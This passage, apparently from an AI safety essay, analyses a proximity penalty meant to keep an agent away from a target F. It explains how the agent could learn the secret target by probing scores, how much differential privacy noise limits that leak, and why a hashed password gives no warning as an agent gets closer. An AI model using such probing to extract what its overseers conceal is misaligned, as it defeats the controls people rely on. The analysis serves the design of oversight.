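With a proximity penalty, the agent is the most worrying reader of the measurements. If the agent calculates the penalty, it has to work out how best to reach *F* after each possible action, which is the planning the operator wanted to prevent. The operator could instead run the measure on a separate machine and return only the scores, but the agent could still learn about the target by proposing slightly different projects and comparing their scores. A score with three categories reveals at most 1.6 bits of information, but a thousand such scores could reveal nearly 1,600.

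Differential privacy could limit this leak, because a secret list of milestones is much like a database of individual records. The operator would add noise to each reading so that the agent couldn't tell whether any particular milestone was on the list. But if one milestone can change a reading by 40 days, even a weak setting of ε = 1 per reading requires noise with a standard deviation of about 57 days, far more than the 10-day error in the example with 100 projects. After ten readings the total would be ε = 10, which allows the agent's odds about a milestone to change by a factor of up to 22,000.

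For one particular string, such as a password, the operator can store a one-way fingerprint instead of a readable description. The fingerprint is easy to calculate from the string but very hard to reverse if the string is long and random. The operator could use it to check whether the agent had written down the exact password. But a string with one wrong character has a completely different fingerprint, so the operator would get no warning as the agent came closer.
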